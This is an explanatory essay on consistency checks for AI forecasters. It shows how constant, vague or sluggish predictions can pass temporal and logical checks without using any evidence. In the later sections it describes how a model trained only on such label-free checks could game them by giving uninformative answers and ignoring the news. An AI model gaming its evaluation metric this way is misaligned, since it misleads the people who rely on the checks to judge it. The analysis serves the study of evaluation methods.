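# Trivially consistent forecasters: constant, vague and sluggish predictions

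## What is a temporal consistency check?

A temporal consistency check is a test of a forecaster that an evaluator can run before anyone knows whether the forecasts were right. The forecaster gives a probability for the same future event today, next week and the week after. If it reasons well, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to give later, so forecasts that tend to rise or fall predictably contain a mistake. Statisticians and economists have long used this idea, and people who test AI systems have recently adopted it, mostly because they don't have to wait for outcomes. However, a forecaster can pass without any skill. It passes trivially if it repeats the same number whatever happens, or words its predictions so vaguely that nothing could count against them. If it moves only slightly towards the truth, its error may be too small to detect.

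### Questions, outcomes and scores

A forecasting question is a yes-or-no question about the future, with a rule for settling the answer and a date by which the rule applies. An example is "Will the central bank cut its main interest rate before 30 June?", once someone has specified the bank and the rate. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) define forecasting as estimating P(Z = 1 | Iₜ), where Z is the question's outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and Iₜ is the information available when the forecaster answers at time t.

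The question resolves when its answer becomes known, and until then the forecaster may give a new probability whenever news comes in. These probabilities, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, form a forecast stream. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, call this a "fixed-event" sequence because every forecast in it concerns the same event. A weather service's daily chance of rain, by contrast, concerns a new day each time.

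Once outcomes exist, the usual mark is the Brier score: take the difference between each forecast and its outcome, square it, and average over the questions. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 earns exactly 0.25, which Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat as the level of random guessing. The score is also proper, meaning that a forecaster minimises it, in expectation, by reporting what it believes. Someone who believes the probability is q and reports p expects to score

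q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and the right-hand side is smallest at p = q.

A low Brier score can mislead, since it is easy to score well on questions that mostly end the same way. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) therefore compared language models with a constant forecast set at the overall frequency of yes. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved after mid-2025, the constant forecast scored 0.216, while four Claude models given only the text of each question scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The models beat the constant forecast by only 0.024 to 0.033, less than half their margin over 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%.

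Calibration is a narrower standard than a good Brier score. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the questions to which it gave 0.7 end in yes, and likewise for every other number it uses. To check this, an evaluator needs a collection of forecasts and, again, their outcomes, because a single question yields only a 0 or a 1.

### Today's forecast and tomorrow's

Someone who expects to assign an event a 70% probability tomorrow should assign it 70% today. If their forecast today is lower, they already have a reason to raise it and should do so now. "Expects" refers to an average here. A person who thinks that tomorrow's phone call is equally likely to leave them at 90% or 50% expects to be at 70%, even though they won't be at 70% after the call. The rule allows large changes of mind, but the person should not be able to predict that their forecast will rise or fall on average.

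In symbols, with Iₜ as before,

pₜ = E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ].

This is the martingale property. (A martingale, in probability theory, is a sequence like a gambler's fortune in a fair game: the best guess at its next value is its present value.) A predictable change in the forecast, in violation of the property, goes by the name of drift. The proof takes two lines. A correct forecast is the expected value of the outcome given the information at the time, so pₜ = E[Z | Iₜ] and pₜ₊₁ = E[Z | Iₜ₊₁]. Then

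E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[Z | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = E[Z | Iₜ] = pₜ.

The middle step is the law of total expectation: average the better-informed estimates over everything one might learn, and the less-informed estimate comes back.

*Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning* (Gögl, Xing and Yau, 2026) gives a medical example. A model uses temperature, heart rate and other vital signs to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 0.30. Laboratory results may later raise or lower this estimate substantially. But if the estimates after laboratory results average 0.45 for patients with these vital signs, then 0.30 was too low even before the results arrived.

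The proof assumes that the forecaster forgets nothing, so Iₜ is part of Iₜ₊₁. It also averages over the news that might arrive, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities. An evaluator with real streams instead averages over the news that did arrive, and the two averages differ if the forecaster's model of the world is wrong. Drift in these streams can therefore come from a reasoning error or from a coherent forecaster with a wrong model. Both are worth finding, but they need different fixes.

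One stream tells the evaluator next to nothing, because a jump from 0.3 to 0.6 may simply be the right response to good news. The test has to run over many. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, took a language model's confidence at the start of its written reasoning and again at the end, using a second model to judge how confident the text was, and fitted a straight line to the changes:

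Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε,

where b is the starting confidence, Δb the change and ε the error term. Under the martingale property the slope β₁ is zero. A positive slope means that high starting values tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model has grown more convinced of whatever it leaned towards at first. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had earlier used a different set-up. They had models extend a run of simple data with invented observations, and compared the prediction made before the invention with the average prediction made after it. Invented data contain no news, so the two should agree. With the models of that time, GPT-4 and Llama 2 among them, Falck and colleagues found violations in some settings, and the drift showed up in the longer runs.

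This test is label-free, meaning that it uses no outcomes. An evaluator can also anchor the test by adding the outcome to the end of each stream as a last "forecast" of 0 or 1. Wilkinson and Ferro proved that the anchored version is stronger. A stream that includes its outcome is a martingale exactly when every forecast in it is calibrated, given the forecasts before it. Without the outcome, the martingale property guarantees calibration only if the last forecast is also calibrated, which an evaluator cannot determine from the forecasts alone.

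### Forecasts that nobody can grade yet

Scoring forecasts against outcomes is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, describes a benchmark on which a new AI system waits 50 days before it enters the main ranking. The wait is much longer for a question about 2040, and long-range questions often matter most for decisions. Old questions with known answers are a partial substitute, but a language model's training data may have included the answers. A consistency check avoids both problems because it doesn't need outcomes. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues could release a set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028 and measure forecasters on it the same day.

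This research programme began with *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023). The paper argues that when an AI system outperforms people at a task, and they can no longer judge whether its answers are correct, they can still recognise answers that cannot all be right. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, an evaluator knows that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, without knowing which one or how the tournament turns out. The paper tests the method on chess engines, forecasts and legal judgements. Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69% when the board was rotated or mirrored in positions where this makes no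 difference.

A temporal consistency check compares a forecaster's answers to the same question at different times. Most checks in this line of work, including the ten logical ones that Paleka and colleagues later assembled, instead compare answers to different but related questions at the same time. Temporal checks also have the limitation that Fluri and colleagues described: a violation proves an error, but the absence of violations proves very little.

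In 2023, AI forecasters better than the best humans were still a future prospect, but recent results put AI systems close to that level. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, although its human comparison dates from 2024. Alexander (2026) goes a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance. With humans and machines this close, asking an expert whether a machine's forecast for 2040 looks sensible is a weak test.

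People who train models can use a quantity computed from a model's answers alone as a training penalty, at any scale and without buying labels. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) makes this case for coherence in general. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how much a bettor could be guaranteed to win by betting against the probabilities that 15 models gave for stock returns. A guaranteed win means the probabilities contradict each other, so the measure doesn't require knowing how the stocks performed. Andrews cautions that coherent beliefs can still be terrible, and that such penalties should supplement other training signals rather than replace them.

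*Recursive forecasting*, Arun's 2026 post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes the most direct proposal to use temporal consistency as supervision. It addresses a worry about models that have always been rewarded soon after each answer in training. Asked about an event months away, such a model may produce whatever looks impressive now, even if it could have forecast the event well. Arun proposes splitting the long forecast into short ones. For an election on 7 November, the developers ask the model on 7 August to predict the answer it will give in September, when they will ask it to predict its October forecast. They reward the August answer by how close it came to the September one, and the September answer by how close it came to the October forecast. The election result determines the reward for the October forecast, so the model receives a reward within a month of each answer.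 The scheme resembles temporal difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains each estimate towards the next one.

The chain depends on its last link, a final reward based on the truth. Arun notes that without this reward, the model could make arbitrary predictions as long as they agreed with its later ones. This matters for the hope of supervising predictions that nobody can grade in time, because those predictions lack the final reward.

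### The two-signal example

For example, a question might have a 50% chance of resolving yes. Before it resolves, two signals arrive one after the other, such as two polls or two laboratory tests. Each points to the true outcome 80% of the time, and the two are independent given the outcome.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the correct forecasts. The forecaster starts at 0.5. After one yes signal, the forecast should be 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and after one no signal it should be 0.2. After two yes signals it should be 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.941, and after two no signals it should be 0.059. One signal of each kind returns it to 0.5. The table covers 1,000 such questions.

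| Signals so far | Correct forecast | Questions in this position | Of which end in yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| One yes | 0.8 | 500 | 400 |
| One no | 0.2 | 500 | 100 |
| Two yes | 0.94 | 340 | 320 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 320 | 160 |
| Two no | 0.06 | 340 | 20 |

The forecaster is calibrated because in every row the share of questions that end in yes matches the forecast. Its Brier score falls from 0.25 at the start to 0.16 after one signal and about 0.118 after two.

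It also passes the temporal check. At the start, 0.8 and 0.2 are equally likely next forecasts, and their average is 0.5. Now take a forecaster who has seen one yes signal and stands at 0.8. The second signal will be yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and no with probability 0.32. The expected next forecast is

0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8,

which is where the forecaster already is. The case after one no signal is the mirror image. The last step, to the outcome, works as well: a forecaster at 0.941 moves to 1 with probability 0.941 and to 0 otherwise, and the average is 0.941.

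The forecaster at 0.8 is more than twice as likely to go up next as to go down. He et al. informally describe the martingale property as the rule that the direction of an update should not be predictable, but taken literally this is too strong. The likely rise is small (0.141) and the unlikely fall is large (0.3), so they cancel when weighted by their probabilities. An evaluator who only counted rises and falls would wrongly conclude that a perfect forecaster's predictions drift.

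This forecaster uses both signals fully, but it could pass without doing so. Wilkinson and Ferro's definition of calibration lets a forecaster use only part of its information, provided that it keeps using whatever it used before. The martingale property requires the expected change in a forecast to be zero but does not restrict the size of the actual changes, so a forecast that never changes also satisfies it.

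## How can a forecast that never changes pass?

A forecaster that answers 0.5 every week passes a temporal check because the expected change in its forecast is always zero. A constant 0.7 or 0.03 also passes, because a label-free check compares a forecast only with the same forecaster's other forecasts.

More elaborate temporal checks have the same weakness. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that the common tests share one form. The evaluator picks some function f of the forecasts so far, multiplies it by the next change, and checks that the product averages zero:

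E[f(p₀, …, pₜ) · (pₜ − pₜ₊₁)] = 0.

One choice of f tests whether rises tend to follow rises, and another tests whether high forecasts tend to fall. A constant forecaster's change is always zero, so the product of that change and f is zero whatever f the evaluator picks. The regression that He and colleagues ran on language models also gives a slope of exactly zero when the forecaster keeps to a different constant on each question. If it uses the same constant for every question, all the starting values are the same and the evaluator can't fit a slope.

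A good forecaster looks slightly worse than a constant one. In the two-signal example, the correct forecast moves up or down by 0.3 after the first signal. Over 1,000 questions, the average move has a standard error of about 0.0095, so chance alone will usually leave it slightly above or below zero. The constant forecaster's average move is exactly zero, so an evaluator who ranked forecasters by the size of their violations would put it first.

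A forecaster could get round a rule that disqualifies streams that never move by tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to add or subtract 0.001. Augenblick and Rabin come close to imposing such a rule, since the statistical theory behind their main test requires beliefs that change.

### Correct forecasts from very little information

The constant forecaster need not be making any mistake in its reasoning. The proof of the martingale property assumed that the forecast was correct given the information Iₜ and that the forecaster forgot none of it. It never required Iₜ to contain everything that was available. Put any smaller body of information Gₜ in its place, and a forecaster who reports

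pₜ = E[Z | Gₜ]

passes by the same two lines, as long as Gₜ only grows. In the extreme case Gₜ contains no news whatever. Then the correct forecast is the base rate, the share of such questions that end in yes, and it stays there until the question resolves. In the two-signal example the base rate is 0.5, so someone who reads neither signal and always answers 0.5 is reasoning perfectly from what they know.

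Statisticians accept this consequence. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, call a forecast "ideal" if it is correct given the information behind it, even if there is none. In their main example, a bank estimates its value at risk, a loss that it should exceed on only, say, 1% of days. One method uses the long-run distribution of losses, and another uses recent market data. A standard test checks whether losses exceeded the estimate on about 1% of days. Both methods pass if the bank has specified them correctly, although the long-run method gives the same figure in a calm market and in a crisis. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives a similar example, with three ideal forecasters who predict how long something will take. One knows only the overall distribution of waiting times, another knows one component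 of the wait, and the third knows two.

The two-signal example also allows intermediate cases. A forecaster who reads only the first signal moves from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 and stays there. One who reads only the second stays at 0.5 until that signal arrives, then moves to 0.8 or 0.2. All four forecasters pass the temporal check equally well, but their final Brier scores are 0.25 for the one who reads neither signal, 0.16 for the two who read one, and 0.118 for the one who reads both.

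The check can even pass a less informed forecaster and fail a better informed one. Suppose someone forecasts from the first signal, forgets it, and then forecasts from the second signal alone. If their first forecast is 0.8, their next will be 0.8 with probability 0.68 and 0.2 with probability 0.32, for an average of 0.608. That is a large predictable fall, so they fail the check. A language model that saw only the latest news article each time it answered would have the same problem. Yet the forgetful forecaster's final score is 0.16, far better than that of the constant forecaster, who passes.

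Augenblick and Rabin say that a person who ignores a signal, or never observes it, satisfies their test. In a related example, a person's beliefs run 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, but the evaluator observes them only at every other step and so records 0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2. The recorded stream still passes, because it could belong to someone who gets no news at some steps and twice as much at others. They argue that this tolerance can be a benefit, and it probably is for their purposes, because an economist testing whether people reason badly shouldn't penalize someone for missing a piece of news. But it is a serious gap when an evaluator wants to know whether a forecaster is any good.

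### Ignoring evidence and underweighting it

A forecaster that ignores a signal is coherent, meaning that its probabilities fit together as the laws of probability require, but one that reads the signal and gives it too little weight is not.

A sluggish forecaster might move only half of the way to the correct forecast. After one yes signal it should move from 0.5 to 0.8, but it stops at 0.65. Another forecaster has a bad connection. Half of the time it receives the real signal, half of the time it receives a random yes or no, and it can't tell which. What it receives matches the true outcome with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, so 0.65 is its correct forecast after a yes.

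The badly connected forecaster and the sluggish forecaster both report 0.65, but on different questions. When the badly connected forecaster reports 0.65, 65% of the questions resolve yes. When the sluggish forecaster reports it, 80% resolve yes, because it reaches 0.65 only after a genuine yes signal. Someone who knows the signal was yes should be at 0.8, and someone who doesn't know should be at 0.5, so the sluggish forecaster's information never justifies 0.65. Further evidence or the outcome may reveal this error, which the constant forecaster does not make.

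A forecaster who reads the poll and deliberately ignores it gives the same reports as one who never saw it, so a test that uses only the reports can't tell the two apart.

### Fifty per cent on everything

An evaluator who has given up on temporal checks could use the ten logical checks that Paleka and colleagues assembled. A constant answer seems much more likely to fail these, since "it will rain" and "it will rain and the train will be late" should rarely have the same probability. In the table, F is the forecast, P, Q and R are events, and F(Q | P) is the forecast for Q given that P happens. The last two columns show the results for a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question, including conditional ones.

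| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | With 0.5 everywhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 1 = 1 | Pass |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 and 0 | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
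| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most F(P) + F(Q) and 1 | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P \| Q)F(Q) + F(P \| not Q)(1 − F(Q)) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | Pass |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 0.5 against 1 | Fail |
| Cond | F(P)F(Q \| P) = F(P and Q) | 0.25 against 0.5 | Fail |
| CondCond | F(P)F(Q \| P)F(R \| P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.125 against 0.5 | Fail |

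A constant forecast passes seven of the ten checks. ExpEvidence (expected evidence), the check most similar to the temporal one, requires today's forecast to equal the average of the forecasts one would make after learning whether Q is true. A constant passes both for the same reason. More surprisingly, it also passes And, Or and AndOr, because forecasts of 0.5 for P, for Q, for both and for either could all be correct if P and Q always happened together.

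The constant forecast fails on questions where that excuse doesn't work. If P and Q always happened together, "Q but not P" would be impossible and Q would be certain given P, so 0.5 is wrong for both. A bettor could exploit the failure on the But check. They pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if P or Q happens, and sell two similar tickets, one on P and one on "Q but not P", for 50 cents each. The ticket they hold pays out exactly when one of the tickets they sold does, so the payouts cancel and they keep the 50 cents they made on the trades.

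A forecaster that always answers 0.5 fails only three of the ten checks, though by wide margins. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by dividing the gap between the two sides by the random error expected in forecasts of that size, and they count anything above 0.129 as a failure. By their formulas, the constant forecaster's violations are 0.58 on But, 0.41 on Cond, 0.69 on CondCond and zero on the other seven checks, for an average of 0.17. OpenAI's o1-mini, which they described in 2024 as one of the best reasoning models so far, was less consistent on average, scoring 0.25 on questions from forecasting websites. It did better than the constant forecaster on But, Cond and CondCond but worse on the other seven checks, and it failed Negation 61% of the time.

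Paleka and colleagues recognise the danger, noting that forecasting 50% on every question passes Paraphrase, ExpEvidence and Negation. It also passes four other checks and fails three. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, says such an agent would be "perfectly consistent and useless". It is useless, but the three failures show that it isn't perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues rely on such failures, because they expect that a forecaster will find it hard to satisfy a wide variety of checks without a consistent model of the world.

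### The independent-coins forecaster

That hope is easy to test with a forecaster that treats every basic question as a separate fair coin toss and multiplies the probabilities correctly. It gives each basic question 50%, "P and Q" 25%, "P or Q" 75%, "Q but not P" 25%, "Q given P" 50%, and three events together 12.5%.

The checks that the constant forecaster failed now hold exactly. The But check requires 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25, Cond requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and CondCond requires 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. AndOr becomes 1 = 0.75 + 0.25, and the new values for "and" and "or" are well within their limits. The remaining checks involve only answers of 50% and work as before. So this forecaster passes all ten checks, and it also passes the temporal check because its answers never change. Its answers use no knowledge of politics, economics or any other subject the questions cover, and it scores 0.25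 on basic questions.

In the two-signal example, let P be "the question ends in yes" and Q be "the first signal is yes". A well-informed forecaster and the coins forecaster both give Q a probability of 0.5. The well-informed forecaster gives P a probability of 0.8 given Q, and gives P and Q together 0.4. The coins forecaster gives 0.5 and 0.25. Both satisfy Cond, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference between 0.8 and 0.5 reflects everything the signal can teach about P, but the laws of probability allow either value. The coins forecaster can therefore see the yes signal and stay at 0.5, consistent with its own conditional forecast. Even a thousand earlier signals that were right four times in five would not change its forecast, because it treats each of them as a separate coin too.

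The coins forecaster still contradicts itself when one event implies another. Suppose P is "Canada wins at least ten gold medals" and Q is "Canada wins at least five". P implies Q, so "P and Q" should have the same probability as P, but the forecaster gives P 50% and "P and Q" 25%. None of the ten checks compares those two numbers, but an eleventh could. Paleka and colleagues suggest training against an adversary, a second AI agent that invents checks it expects the forecaster to fail, and such an agent would presumably find this one.

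A forecaster can fix this with logic alone. There are three possible cases, in which Canada wins ten or more, five to nine, or fewer than five. A forecaster who gives each case a third will put P at 1/3, Q at 2/3 and "both" at 1/3. Any non-negative weights on the cases that add up to one are coherent, so an adversary limited to the laws of probability would never find a contradiction, however many checks it invented. I therefore think the hope of Paleka and colleagues is half right. To pass a wide variety of checks, a forecaster does have to understand how questions bear on each other, which the models they tested often failed to do, but it doesn't have to know anything about how things turn out.

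FutureSearch tries to catch forecasts that are logically consistent but absurd when taken together. In its example, an agent gives Russia an 8% chance of invading a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance of invading Austria. These forecasts imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is a seven in eight chance that it invades Austria. An AI reviewer looks for such absurdities, repairs them, and records how far the forecasts had to move. This is sensible, but it requires knowledge from outside the forecasts, in this case about Russia and Austria, and FutureSearch says the approach relies on each forecast being reasonable to begin with.

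### Good's theorem

If a constant forecaster can be fully coherent, does coherence give it any reason to read the news? Philosophers have asked a version of this question for more than a century. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes an example that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. A card drawn from a full pack lies face down on a table, so the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But the card has a mark on its back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Both probabilities are correct given the information they are based on, so why should anyone prefer the second?

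The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known answer in 1967, although Frank Ramsey, Hosiasson and L. J. Savage had all produced similar arguments before him. Good's theorem concerns an agent who must choose an act and may first make an observation that costs nothing. Write uᵢⱼ for the value of act j if hypothesis i is true, and let k run over the possible results of the observation. Then define

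f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ,

which is the part of act j's expected value that comes from the cases where result k turns up. An agent who doesn't look must use the same act in all of these cases, so the best it can expect is

maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

An agent who looks can pick the best act for each result separately, and expects

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first, because an agent who looks can still choose the same act every time. The two are equal only if a single act is best whatever the agent observes.

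For a forecaster, the acts are the probabilities it might report, and the value is the Brier score with its sign reversed. In the two-signal example, a forecaster that doesn't look should report 0.5, which gives an expected score of 0.25. Planning to read the first signal and report 0.8 or 0.2 lowers the expected score to 0.16, and the forecaster can calculate this before reading the signal. Holzmann and Eulert prove more generally that, under proper scores, using more information correctly improves a forecaster's expected score unless the extra information leaves all of its forecasts unchanged.

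One objection is that Good showed only why an agent should gather new evidence, while the original puzzle was why it should use the evidence it already has. Good replied that existing evidence is like a written record, and that consulting the record is a free observation. The reply seems right, and it also applies to a model that is given a news article and doesn't use it.

So a coherent forecaster who wants a good score has a reason to look at free evidence. But the theorem describes what such a forecaster would choose if offered that evidence. A forecaster who had no such offer, or who turned it down, can still be coherent, and the forecasts don't show whether there was an offer.

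A forecaster's reason to look at the signal also depends on its beliefs. The coins forecaster thinks the signal has no bearing on the outcome, so it expects to report 0.5 and score 0.25 whether it looks or not. It therefore expects to gain nothing from the evidence, and Good's theorem holds for it with equality.

Suppose that developers reward a model only for passing label-free checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to exploit consistency as a training measure, and the theorem shows how easily it could do so. A model that repeats the coins forecaster's answers already gets full marks on the ten checks and the temporal one. No news could make other answers score higher, so reading the news would not increase the model's reward.

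## When do the checks catch a forecaster who updates too little?

The sluggish forecaster closes only a fraction α of the gap between its current forecast and the correct one, so its next change tends to be in the same direction as the last. A temporal check tests for predictable changes of this kind.

In the two-signal example with α = 0.5, the forecaster stands at 0.65 after a yes signal, not at the correct 0.8. A second yes takes it half of the way to 0.941, which is 0.796, and a no takes it half of the way back to 0.5, which is 0.575. A second yes has probability 0.68, so the average next forecast is

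0.68 × 0.796 + 0.32 × 0.575 = 0.725.

After a yes signal, the forecaster is at 0.65, so it drifts up by 0.075 on average. After a no signal, it drifts down by the same amount, from 0.35 to 0.275 on average. The second moves therefore average to zero over all the questions, so an evaluator must separate the questions on which the forecaster leans towards yes from those on which it leans towards no before averaging.

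The same steps work for any α. After a yes signal the forecaster stands at 0.5 + 0.3α, while the correct next forecast averages 0.8. The remaining gap is 0.3(1 − α), and the forecaster will close a fraction α of it:

drift = 0.3α(1 − α).

The drift is zero for both the perfect updater (α = 1) and the constant forecaster (α = 0). It is largest halfway between them, at α = 0.5, where it equals the 0.075 in the example. A forecaster with α = 0.05, who has learned almost nothing from the signals, has the same drift of 0.014 as one with α = 0.95, who has learned nearly everything. So the size of the drift doesn't show how good the forecaster is.

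### Underreaction without self-contradiction

The forecaster at 0.65 could find its own mistake. A forecast of 0.65 implies that the probability of a second yes is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59, which makes the expected next forecast 0.705. Because this is higher than 0.65, the forecaster should already have raised its forecast.

Some forecasters who update too little get no such warning. Augenblick and Rabin model underreaction through odds. In the two-signal example, a yes signal should multiply the odds on yes by four (0.8/0.2), but an underreactor might multiply them by only two. This forecaster goes from 0.5 to 0.667 after one yes and to 0.8 after two, and returns to 0.5 after one signal of each kind. Those are the right forecasts for someone who thinks the signals are correct two times in three, so by its own probabilities the forecaster expects no change. On real questions, however,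 its next forecast after one yes averages 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.704, a drift of 0.037.

An evaluator can therefore catch a forecaster that updates too little only by tracking its forecasts as news arrives, not by asking it today what it expects to predict tomorrow.

### Training a forecaster to reduce its drift

If drift is a sign of error, a developer might train a model to reduce it. In the two-signal example, the squared drift is

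L(α) = 0.09α²(1 − α)²,

and its slope is 0.18α(1 − α)(1 − 2α). Gradient descent, the usual way to train such models, changes α in whichever direction lowers L. Above α = 0.5 the slope is negative, so α rises towards 1 and the forecaster learns to use its evidence fully. Below 0.5 the slope is positive and α falls towards 0. A model that starts at 0.4 ends as a constant forecaster with a perfect training score.

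This happens because the model can close the gap between today's forecast and the later one in two ways. It can move today's forecast to where the later one will be, or it can stop the later one from moving. The full gradient includes both effects, and for a very sluggish forecaster, stopping the later forecast from moving lowers the loss faster.

The developer can block the second way by treating the later forecast as a fixed target. The standard method is to use the "semi-gradient", which ignores a parameter's effect on the target, although the developer recomputes the target after each update. *Dual RL* (2023) distinguishes it from the full gradient. Temporal-difference learning usually works this way. With the later forecast fixed, the slope of the squared gap becomes −0.18α(1 − α), which is negative between 0 and 1, so α rises from any starting point in that range. At exactly 0 the slope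 is zero, and the constant forecaster does not change.

In practice the full gradient can do worse than the formula for L suggests. A developer never observes the drift on a single question, only the actual change, and the average squared change contains chance variation as well as drift. For the second signal it is

0.09α²(1 − α)² + 0.042α².

The first term is the squared drift and the second is the variance, which is the spread of the changes around their average. The variance grows with α because a forecaster that uses more of the news changes its forecast more, and the sum rises all the way from α = 0 to α = 1. Penalising squared changes therefore pushes every forecaster towards the constant, including one that began as a perfect updater.

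Kobeissi and Bach (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting*, prove an extreme version of this result. They study a model that estimates the future reward from a system that changes partly at random, and let the time between observations shrink towards zero. The variance term then grows without limit unless the estimate is the same everywhere, so gradient descent on the squared error "can only converge to a constant". The semi-gradient method avoids this because it uses the change itself rather than its square, so the chance variation averages out. They prove it converges to a useful answer when the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features.

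This one-parameter illustration is a favourable case because, for any value of α, the forecaster has access to the correct forecast and either moves towards it or stays still. A real model has many parameters, and its later forecasts may be confident and wrong. Using those forecasts as fixed targets would then train the model to make the same errors earlier. Fixing the target also doesn't guarantee stable training. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) notes that the method can become unstable when a model learns from its own estimates, and proves only that it converges to a somewhat biased answer under an added condition.

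*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes training language models on a consistency measure of this sort. The models answer multiple-choice questions, and the training loss compares a model's current prediction with the one it makes after generating several more steps. This training greatly reduced violations of the martingale property. The reduction is good if the models moved towards α = 1, but moving towards α = 0 would also have reduced violations, and only a measure of accuracy can distinguish the two cases.

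### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's test can be used to detect sluggishness without knowing the signals. It compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast stream, with the reduction in uncertainty. Uncertainty at a forecast of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who satisfies the martingale property, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement is too low if a forecaster becomes certain with hardly any change of mind, and too high if they keep changing their mind without becoming more certain.

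The proof needs one line of algebra. For a single step,

(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² − [pₜ(1 − pₜ) − pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)] = (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁).

The left-hand side is movement minus uncertainty reduction. As in the other common tests, the right-hand side multiplies the change in the forecast by something known beforehand, so it averages zero. It is positive when the forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away, so the test can pick up a predictable pull towards or away from the middle.

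Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the rule with a forecast of whether two fair coins will both land heads. It starts at 25%. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 50%, then goes to 0% or 100% after the second coin, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 either way. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so expected movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

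The same calculation applies beyond coins. If a stream runs until the question resolves, its final uncertainty is zero, so its expected movement must equal its initial uncertainty, whatever news arrives on the way. For a question that starts at 50%, the expected movement is 0.25.

The table applies this anchored test to the two-signal example. Each column gives the average squared move at that step.

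| Forecaster | First signal | Second signal | Outcome | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (α = 1) | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.118 | 0.250 |
| Nearly correct (α = 0.95) | 0.081 | 0.038 | 0.118 | 0.237 |
| Sluggish (α = 0.5) | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| Very sluggish (α = 0.05) | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.229 | 0.230 |
| Constant (α = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The sluggish forecaster fails because it moves about 31% too little. The constant forecaster learned nothing but still passes, because all of its movement comes in one large jump when the question resolves. The squared size of each forecaster's last jump is the Brier score of its final forecast, so the outcome column also ranks the forecasters by accuracy. The sluggish forecaster fails even though its score of 0.134 is much closer to the correct forecaster's 0.118 than to the constant forecaster's 0.25.

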